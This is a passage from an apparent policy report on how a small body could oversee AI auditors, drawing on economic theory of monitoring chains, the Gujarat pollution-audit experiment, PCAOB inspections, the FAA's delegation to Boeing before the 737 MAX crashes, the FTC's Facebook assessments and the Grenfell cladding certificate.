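The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up that problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the guards they set over their wives. Hurwicz says that if every guard needs a guard, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of them. Even if each guard watches several others, the guards may run out of capacity. Rules that leave nobody anything to gain by legally departing from them are not enough, because people can also break the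 law. Hurwicz still thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, and he described several ways a short chain of guards can work.

One approach is to include some people who are honest by conviction and strong enough to influence others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and gives the example of judges who sincerely try to apply the constitution. Every small oversight body depends on such people to some extent. But outsiders can't easily identify them, and a body of three specialists could lose its only intervenor to a better-paid job.

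Voters can also end the chain of oversight by removing officials who tolerate corruption. In AI auditing, voters would rarely know that anything was wrong until a disaster, and perhaps not even then. But elected officials can investigate on their behalf. The staff of New York's elected State Comptroller, for example, exposed the city's weak reviews of bias audits.

Self-interest can also lead officials to expose misconduct. Hurwicz describes an agency whose employees took bribes and shared them with their supervisors, until higher officials organised a sting that advanced their own careers. AI inspectors are more likely to have a career incentive to stay quiet, because their next job may be with a firm they inspect. The incentive Hurwicz describes is stronger for someone outside the field, such as a state auditor or a prosecutor, who gains by exposing a failure and has no prospect of a job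 at a developer.

Hurwicz's last suggestion is a circle in which one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Accreditors who assess one another are in a similar arrangement. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards in a circle have some control over their own monitors and can protect one another. An accreditor that fails a colleague one year may be assessed by that colleague's friends the next.

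Strulovici also proves a more general result about chains in which each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor who catches somebody can offer to keep quiet for a bribe. To prevent this, the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine the culprit faces. But a large reward tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so the fine for false accusation must be larger, and the next monitor needs a still larger reward for exposing it. If investigations sometimes fail to find real wrongdoing, the rewards have to grow without limit. For example, when an investigation costs a tenth of the largest possible reward and succeeds half the time, each reward must eventually exceed the last by about 5%. No society can pay for this indefinitely. Stopping the chain early doesn't help, because the last monitor then has no reason to be honest, which removes the previous monitor's reason, and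 so on back to the start.

The proof assumes that nobody in the chain has any ethical motives and that every neighbouring pair can strike a secret deal. Real oversight bodies employ people with consciences, and a bribe is risky if a colleague might report it. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. For a small body, this makes recruitment and whistleblower protection more important than another layer of review.

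*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that avoids a chain of monitors by making the monitor responsible for monitoring. If workers nearly always behave, a monitor who reports that all is well without checking will nearly always be right. Under the contract, the employer therefore sometimes secretly asks a worker to misbehave, and pays the monitor for noticing. Workers still behave almost all the time, which is close enough for most purposes.

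An AI oversight body could occasionally arrange for a developer to give its auditor the wrong version of a model. If one audit in ten contained such a planted fault, and missing it carried a $2 million penalty, an auditor that never checked would expect to lose $200,000 per audit, more than the $100,000 it saved by not checking. The body would not need staff who could repeat the audit, because it would already know what the auditor should have found.

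The arrangement still requires someone to trust the oversight body. Strulovici notes that the employer and the monitored worker, here the oversight body and the developer, could collude. They could agree to ruin a strict auditor by planting a fault that nobody could have found. The developer could also warn a friendly auditor that a test was coming. Keeping the test secret within the developer would reduce the risk of a warning. To reduce the risk of an unfair test, the body could leave a sealed description of each planted fault with a court beforehand. An accused auditor could then have other experts judge whether the fault was detectable.

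## Do auditors report more truthfully when someone re-checks their work?

Economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure the pollution from factories. In 2009 and 2010, the state's pollution regulator let the economists change the rules for choosing, paying and checking the auditors of more than 200 plants. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was over the limit. The plants also polluted less.

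### How factories bought clean reports

The old system resembled the one Illinois has chosen for AI, since each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the Gujarat High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because state inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants.

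On paper, the system was stricter than Illinois's. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and a certificate from the board, renewed every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports and close a plant that broke its permit.

In practice, the board thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished because the board did not follow them up. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800 to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

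### The experiment

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each chosen plant, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by returning to the plant unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew what share of readings the colleges would check, but not which ones.

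In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Under those rules, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit, and a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.

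| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement by auditors, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Some of the gap under the old rules may not be the auditors' fault. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, while the back-checks came as a surprise. But extra filtering on audit days would not explain why so many readings were just under the limit. And because plants under both sets of rules knew their audit dates in advance, it cannot easily explain why false reports fell.

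Better auditors joining the scheme would not explain it either. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The share of readings these firms reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower at the plants with the new rules. A firm that had become more skilled or more conscientious would have reported differently at all its plants.

### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

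About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, and there was no clear difference in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

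The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts and many of them started far above the limits. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, one of the water measures, is 30 milligrams per litre, but back-checks at plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 60 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average plant far above the limit.

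The heaviest polluters also risked the most from an honest report. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. The audits changed behaviour because a regulator was prepared to act on them. In Illinois, no official has to read the AI audit reports, so more honest auditing might change behaviour much less.

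### Which of the new rules mattered?

The researchers introduced the rules together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Some of the rules would also have been weak alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Auditors who were paid more but never checked could keep the extra money or pass it back to the client. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

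Some evidence on the individual rules exists, though it does not come from random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants with the new rules fell gradually during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began. The auditors probably reported more truthfully once accuracy raised their pay. Among plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at one plant reported more accurately at others, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

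Reporting had already improved in the first year, when failing a back-check carried no stated penalty. In the deterrence formula, L, the auditor's loss if caught, therefore depended on what auditors feared would happen. They may have feared losing their certificates or their place in a scheme that paid nearly twice the usual fee. This is encouraging for a body with weak powers to fine auditors, provided it controls something they want.

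The study is much less informative about an oversight body with few staff, because the back-checks were well resourced. They covered one visit in five, which is a high rate, and the auditors made many visits. At that rate, a firm in Gujarat that visited ten plants three times each in a year would have a 99.9% chance of at least one back-check. An AI auditor that completed two audits a year would have only a 36% chance, or 19% if the oversight body re-checked one audit in ten.

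The colleges also had an easier job than someone re-checking an AI evaluation would, because they had the equipment and experience to take the same measurements and did not depend on the auditor's files. Duflo and colleagues consider back-checks a good substitute for the planted faults that Rahman proposes, because pollution varies so much from plant to plant that an auditor who invents a plausible figure will often be wrong.

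The Gujarat auditors mostly understood the task but had a reason to misreport. Marlow, the auditor in the hypothetical case, mistakenly believed it had tested the right version of Tern's model. Random assignment and a fixed fee would not have corrected that mistake, but a back-check might have exposed it.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors and the people back-checking them might start to collude.

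### Doubling the inspections did little

During the audit experiment, the same economists tested more frequent visits by the regulator itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that they doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and had the board assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Some plants that would have been just over the limit moved just under it, but pollution did not fall much.

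The extra visits went mostly to plants that were unlikely to face the board's harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues found that the board usually inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. The random inspections turned up many more moderate violations but no more extreme ones, because inspectors were already visiting the worst polluters. The board rarely imposed its harshest penalties on other plants, so an average plant had little to fear from another visit. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own account for general readers, compares this to deterring speeding by impounding the car of one offender in a hundred.

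Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the board and the plants respond to each other. In its simulations, inspecting a plant the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. That figure depends on the model, since the experiment did not randomly give the board extra visits to use as it liked. The board also had poor information, because its inspectors judged a year of pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each.

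Random back-checks appeared to work while random inspections did little because the consequences were different. In the second year of the audit experiment, every auditor could earn more by being more accurate, whereas the board mainly punished plants with extreme violations. An AI oversight body that acted only against flagrant fraud would probably gain little by re-checking more auditors at random. It would gain more if auditors also lost something for ordinary mistakes, such as part of a fee or a good public rating.

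A new body would also find it hard to target its re-checks. After years of inspections, Gujarat's board knew which plants to watch, but a state office that began overseeing AI auditors in 2028 would have no such history. Random re-checks might be a sensible way to start, if only to learn which auditors need more attention.

### What inspections do to financial auditors

The evidence on the PCAOB comes from statistical comparisons, not experiments. Every American firm that audits US-listed companies is subject to PCAOB inspection, so researchers measuring the effect of inspections have no exempt American firms to use as a comparison. They have therefore looked abroad, where some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of US-listed companies.

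Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client might not survive, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups did not observably differ before PCAOB inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries allowing access simply had better auditors. The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

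An earlier version of the work, *Blind Spots*, treats access as similar to the threat of inspection. An auditor open to inspection may be more careful before any inspector arrives. But Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a first PCAOB inspection improved foreign audit firms' work more than the threat alone did. They studied the firms' work for clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. The PCAOB's remit is the audits of US-listed companies, so auditors seem to have applied what they learned to other clients. An oversight body that inspected only a few audits could benefit from the same effect if the firm repeated the same faults in its other audits.

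*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) compares American audit firms that received different amounts of criticism from inspectors. It covers audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an "adverse opinion". Such opinions had become rarer between 2005 and 2009, and regulators suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at this work.

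DeFond and Lennox tested whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised their work on controls in a larger share of inspected audits. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% after a report with little criticism (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% after one with a lot (the 90th).

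DeFond and Lennox tested whether nervous auditors were just condemning more clients by looking at companies whose accounts for the same period contained serious errors, which implies that their controls were weak. Auditors were more likely to give these companies adverse opinions after receiving heavy criticism. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work, though the increase was statistically clear only for the larger audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

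This is good evidence that criticism changes auditing, but it covers one kind of audit over four years. The PCAOB also did not choose all the audits it inspected at random, so its criticisms may not represent a firm's usual work. Inspectors criticised auditors for testing controls badly or misjudging how serious a known problem was, but never for missing a real weakness. The published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) notes that earlier research had generally found little evidence that inspections improve American audits. Many auditors told researchers that inspectors were penalising reasonable differences in professional judgment, which the PCAOB denies.

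All this research relies on indirect measures of audit quality, because nobody repeats the audit. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared the usual measures with the faults that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Several measures matched the inspection results as researchers had hoped, but audits with going-concern opinions tended to have more faults, and auditors may use these opinions partly as a disclaimer. This weakens one of Lamoreaux's three measures but not the other two. Inspection findings are also an imperfect benchmark, since inspectors miss some faults and auditors dispute some of the findings.

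### Auditors who know when the inspector is coming

In Gujarat, auditors could not tell which readings the colleges would check. Large accountancy firms also inspect their own audits, but their staff can often predict which ones will be inspected. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that teams put more effort into those audits, which improves their chances of a good rating. They return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. After a bad rating, they work harder on the same client in future, but the client's accounts improve only if the PCAOB has not found the firm's internal inspections deficient.

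A small AI oversight body could easily become predictable in the same way. If it always inspected the audit of a company's largest model, auditors would prepare that file carefully and could take less care with the others. This is another reason to choose some audits at random.

### Familiar clients and lenient auditors

Fashion and electronics brands often send auditors to the factories they buy from to check for unpaid overtime, blocked fire exits and similar abuses. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what makes these auditors strict or lenient. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to a 2021 summary by Hugill and colleagues. Auditors reported fewer violations if someone on the team had visited the supplier before, if the team had less experience or training, if all its members were men, or if the supplier paid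 for the audit instead of the buyer.

These are differences in what auditors reported, and no second team went back to check what they had missed. A supplier may have fewer violations on a later visit because it fixed the earlier ones. Buyers may also pay for audits mainly where they expect trouble. The finding about training is harder to explain this way, though companies may well send their best auditors to the worst factories.

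Even so, the pattern is consistent with the Gujarat evidence on the danger of letting the audited company pay. It also suggests some warning signs that an oversight body could check easily. An official who doesn't know how to test a model could still use a list of names, dates and fees to see which AI auditors kept returning to the same developer or sent inexperienced teams. The list would not prove that any audit was bad, but it would help a body with three inspectors decide where to send them.

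### Nobody measured a smaller overseer

None of these studies measures what happens when an overseer loses staff. In Gujarat, checking of auditors rose from almost none to a great deal, and factory inspections doubled from a low level. Lamoreaux compared places that the PCAOB could inspect with places it could not. The tax trial in Lima kept the amount of enforcement almost constant and changed only how the city used it.

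Cutting inspections may not simply reverse the gains from increasing them. Auditors who have trained their staff and bought better tools might keep up their standards for years after the inspectors leave. The models of enforcement with limited capacity suggest that standards could instead hold at first, then fall quickly once enough auditors realise that nobody can pursue them all.

Comparing the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year with those it inspects every three years gives only limited evidence on the effect of re-checking. The PCAOB sets the interval by the number of listed clients, so the two groups also differ in size. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* points out that firms inspected every three years have fewer chances to learn from inspectors and less exposure to the PCAOB's penalties. But a small firm that has always been inspected every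 three years is not in the same position as one that has just lost its yearly inspection.

The PCAOB plans to cut its staff by about 5% in 2026, which may eventually provide some evidence, but the cut is small and the focus of inspections is changing at the same time. An AI oversight body could learn more by randomly assigning some auditors a one-in-five chance of a re-check and others a one-in-twenty chance. With only ten frontier auditors, it would struggle to distinguish any effect from luck. California's register of AI auditors might be long enough for such a trial if the state did re-checks.

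## What happens when a regulator delegates checks it cannot supervise?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of their employers' work on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised a unit of about 1,500 who did this. In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had a dangerous flaw. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

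Several official investigations later traced how the FAA missed the flaw. The office was badly outnumbered, but the investigators also found problems that more staff would not have solved.

### How Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

Before the FAA approves a new aircraft design, the manufacturer must show that the design meets hundreds of detailed regulations. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA cannot check all of this itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. Since 2009 it has delegated to large companies through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA authorises the company, and some of its employees, called "unit members", check compliance for the FAA. They stay on the company's payroll but must act independently of it when doing these checks.

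The FAA keeps some decisions for itself and supervises the unit members who make the rest. One office did both jobs for Boeing's designs. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from the United States, eight other countries and the European Union to review how it had approved the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), puts the office's staff at 45, including 24 engineers. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general later counted 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. On the first count, Boeing's unit had more than 60 people for every engineer in the office. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them had little experience of the work.

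### Warnings in 2011 and 2015

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had criticised the programme twice before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Under earlier forms of delegation, the FAA approved every person who acted for it at a company. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (OIG, 2011) found that companies could choose these people themselves after two years in the programme, or sooner if the FAA agreed.

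At one manufacturer, FAA engineers wanted to remove a unit member who had approved a fuel system that they thought broke the rules. The company took nearly a year to suspend him, during which he kept approving data for the FAA. The company also promoted someone to a management post in its unit although the FAA had described him in its records as consistently lacking integrity. FAA engineers had a computer tool for finding the riskiest projects, but they complained that it tended to rate projects as low risk whatever they entered. The FAA withdrew it for revision in 2009.

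The second warning was about staffing. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) found that the FAA's model for predicting its staffing needs left out the Boeing office, the largest of its kind. The FAA therefore did not know whether that office had enough staff.

The FAA was also using its staff badly. About half of the 123 findings from its audits of five companies concerned minor paperwork errors, such as a company using its marketing name instead of its official one. The FAA and another company spent more than a year resolving a complaint about informal notes left in a project file.

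One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 factory employees who acted for the FAA, and reviewed the work of nine in a year. The inspector general's statistician thought a suitable sample would have been almost 60. If a tenth of the 400 had been doing poor work, nine random reviews would have had a 38% chance of missing all of them, compared with about 0.1% for 60 reviews. The inspector blamed limited resources and travel, so more money might have helped.

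The FAA agreed to provide better tools for targeting its oversight by the end of March 2017, the same month it approved the 737 MAX. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still had not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing these companies.

### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

The flawed software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first added it because the new model might otherwise have failed the handling rules at high speed. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed when it was close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. The software did not compare readings from several sensors, so a false reading from one could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

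The FAA's difficulties began when Boeing left the MCAS software off its list of significant changes from an older model. The FAA relied on that list, so it paid MCAS little attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have highlighted MCAS as new, because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a tanker aircraft.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. FAA test pilots knew about it by the summer of 2016 because they were flying the aircraft. Gates reports that Boeing also mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance. Even so, important FAA staff did not understand when MCAS would activate or what might happen if it did so repeatedly.

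FAA staff could not have got a full picture of MCAS from the files Boeing submitted, because its description was scattered across revised versions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of possible failures, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal papers. Its safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react if MCAS misfired.

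The FAA originally planned to do its own review of the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that Boeing's chief engineer on the project approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

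A different group at the FAA decided how much training pilots needed. During certification, somebody removed references to the MCAS software from the draft operating manual. The training group was therefore not fully aware of the software, and airline pilots could not read about it.

FAA engineers fully understood MCAS only after the first crash. They questioned Boeing in January 2019 and concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have learned from Boeing's safety assessment how the software worked. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

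### Would more staff have caught the flaw?

More engineers would probably have improved the FAA's chances of getting a safer MCAS design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that staff shortages may have left too few FAA specialists on the project. It also believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS. With more experienced engineers, the office would have had less reason to hand the safety documents to Boeing.

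But a larger office reading the same documents would have lacked the same information. In the Marlow and Tern case, the evidence the inspector needed no longer existed. Boeing still had the missing information, and the FAA could have demanded it, but only if someone realised it was missing. A rule could have required manufacturers to report every change to software that can move the flight controls, with one up-to-date description of how the software works. This would have needed few extra staff. A similar rule could require AI developers to tell auditors whenever they change a model or its safeguards after testing.

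The FAA also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. Its guidance assumed that pilots would react to some malfunctions within three seconds, an assumption that goes back to at least 1968. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even when they expected them. A specialist might have questioned the assumption, but hiring more engineers without that training might not have helped. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, so stricter compliance with it would not have been enough.

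Boeing's own experts were less likely to speak up because they were under pressure. The FAA office interviewed unit members, found undue pressure on them, and required Boeing to correct it. The inspector general documented cases in which managers pressed unit members to approve work without enough time to review it. Unit members also had to try to resolve issues within Boeing's unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only on narrow technical questions, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

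Some unit members also had conflicting jobs. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass those tests. A larger FAA office could have met such people more often, but its managers would also have had to be willing to support them. In the 2011 case, FAA managers had approved a candidate for a key post in a manufacturer's unit even though their own engineers had raised more objections to that candidate than to any other.

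Boeing also misled the FAA. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee to stand trial. A regulator of any size can be deceived, but the FAA's test pilots already knew what the training group had not been told, and a meeting between them might have exposed the deception with little effort.

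### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restored the FAA's power to approve individual unit members and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating decisions on critical design features. These measures address who does the checks and what the FAA is told, as well as staffing.

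Change was slow. In 2021 the FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's new recommendations, but it expected some to take almost five years. In February 2024 an expert panel required by law reported that members of Boeing's unit still feared retaliation for raising concerns, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

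In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX, which landed safely. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, which was a manufacturing fault, unlike the flaw in MCAS. Boeing's unit had not signed off this aircraft, because the FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX in 2019. Taking back the final check did not prevent the accident, perhaps because an inspector cannot easily see bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft.

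The inspector general then examined how the FAA oversaw Boeing's factories. In October 2024 it made 16 recommendations to fix what it called a "failing system", according to the Anchorage Daily News article *FAA's 'failing system' of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

Boeing has since regained much of its authority. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's place in the ODA programme for three years. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again been able to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of concerns about production quality.

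From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, so this time the FAA did not rely only on Boeing's assurances. The FAA (2026) says that findings about production quality were comparable over eight months, whichever of them issued the certificates. Alternating is a sensible way to test whether a delegate is more lenient than the regulator. However, Boeing presumably knew whose week it was, and the results would also match if both missed the same faults. The trial covered the final stage of production, so it gives no evidence about how well Boeing's unit would judge a new design.

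### Why regulators delegate anyway

The FAA could not have done Boeing's certification work with the people it had. In 2015 it employed about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing's unit alone had more people than that. The FAA told the inspector general that without the ODA programme, American aircraft production and repairs would face unacceptable delays. In 2004 the GAO found that outside people and organisations did about 90% of the FAA's safety certification work, which let the agency focus its own staff on the most critical tasks.

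The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities use delegation, and concludes that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. It credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in an exceptional safety record. Over five years, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had one passenger death in more than ten years.

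The FAA has delegated work to companies since 1956, so that record is strong evidence that delegation does not always fail. It is weaker evidence that the FAA supervised well, because pilots, airlines and maintenance crews also keep passengers safe, and most flights use designs already proven in service. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that engineers can know jetliners to be reliable in a way that they cannot know nuclear reactors to be, because airlines fly many similar aircraft for millions of hours, and manufacturers change the designs slowly and learn from each failure. MCAS was new to the 737, so the long record of earlier models was little evidence of its safety. Frontier AI models have even less of a record, because developers replace them so quickly.

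Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, gives a reason for delegation that hiring more staff would not remove. Judging an advanced technology takes practical knowledge that people gain mainly by building and testing it, and much of that knowledge is never written down. The regulator's engineers mostly lack this knowledge, so regulators delegate technical questions to the manufacturer's engineers, who have it. In practice, regulators mainly judge whether they can trust those engineers, rather than judging the aircraft directly.

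If Downer is right, the FAA's most damaging decision may have been to let companies choose their own unit members. It had already delegated much of the job of judging the technology, and now it was also delegating the job of judging the people who did it. The 2020 law reversed that decision. An AI oversight body that cannot assess a dangerous-capability test could similarly check who ran it, what else they were working on and whether anyone had pressed them for a result. These checks would matter especially for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

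But Downer's argument can be taken too far. The international reviewers did not build the 737 MAX, yet in about five months they found serious weaknesses in Boeing's safety analysis. They knew where to look because of two crashes, and many of them had certified aircraft themselves. They also spent two weeks examining Boeing's own records. Outsiders with relevant experience can judge technology if they see enough of it. Trust in people also would not have protected the FAA against honest mistakes. Boeing, for example, reused an assumption about reaction times from earlier aircraft without testing it again.

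### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, used outside professionals instead of company employees to check on Facebook. It had accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their data. An order that became final in 2012 required Facebook to run a privacy programme and pay an independent assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accountancy firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

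PwC concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. In December 2015, *The Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook. A personality quiz had collected information on the people who took it and on their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook learned of the problem in 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but the redacted version of PwC's report that the FTC released does not mention it.

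Facebook may not have told PwC about the use of data that its controls failed to prevent. PwC was also assessing controls that Facebook's own managers had described, so it could have tested them correctly and still missed that use. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing, because Boeing's documents determined what FAA reviewers noticed.

The FTC had few people to read such reports. In 2019 it told Congress that about 40 full-time employees worked on privacy and data security, while Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff. Those 40 employees could not have repeated PwC's work at Facebook and at the other companies under similar orders. But in 2017 an employee who had read the newspaper story could have taken an hour or two to ask why the assessment did not discuss it. Answering that question would have required Facebook's cooperation.

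In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a stricter order. Assessors now have to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers tell them. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove one that does poor work. The assessor does most of the extra work and Facebook pays for it, but the FTC still needs someone who can recognise a poor assessment.

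## Why has accreditation missed failing certifiers?

Accreditors specialise in checking certifiers, whereas for the FTC, reading PwC's reports on Facebook was one task among many. Even so, specialist oversight has failed to catch certifiers that passed dangerous products. In Britain, the national accreditor went on approving a certifier and a laboratory whose work had helped manufacturers sell combustible materials for tall buildings. In the EU, a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while holding a valid certificate, and the authorities overseeing certifiers did not realise how little the certifiers were checking.

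### The certificate for the Grenfell panels

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The main fuel was the polyethylene core of the wall panels, which Arconic had sold in Britain since 2008 as Reynobond 55 PE. Arconic could show buyers a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier of building products. The BBA was accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, which is funded mostly by fees from the organisations it accredits.

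Builders can rivet these panels flat to a frame or fold them into trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails. Some people at the BBA knew that the method of fixing could change how the panels burned. But according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), the BBA never asked Arconic for fire tests of the cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. Its certificate stated that panels with a plain polyethylene core could be regarded as Class 0, a British fire rating for surfaces, although the BBA had no evidence that they met it. The certificate also did not distinguish between the two ways of fixing the panels.

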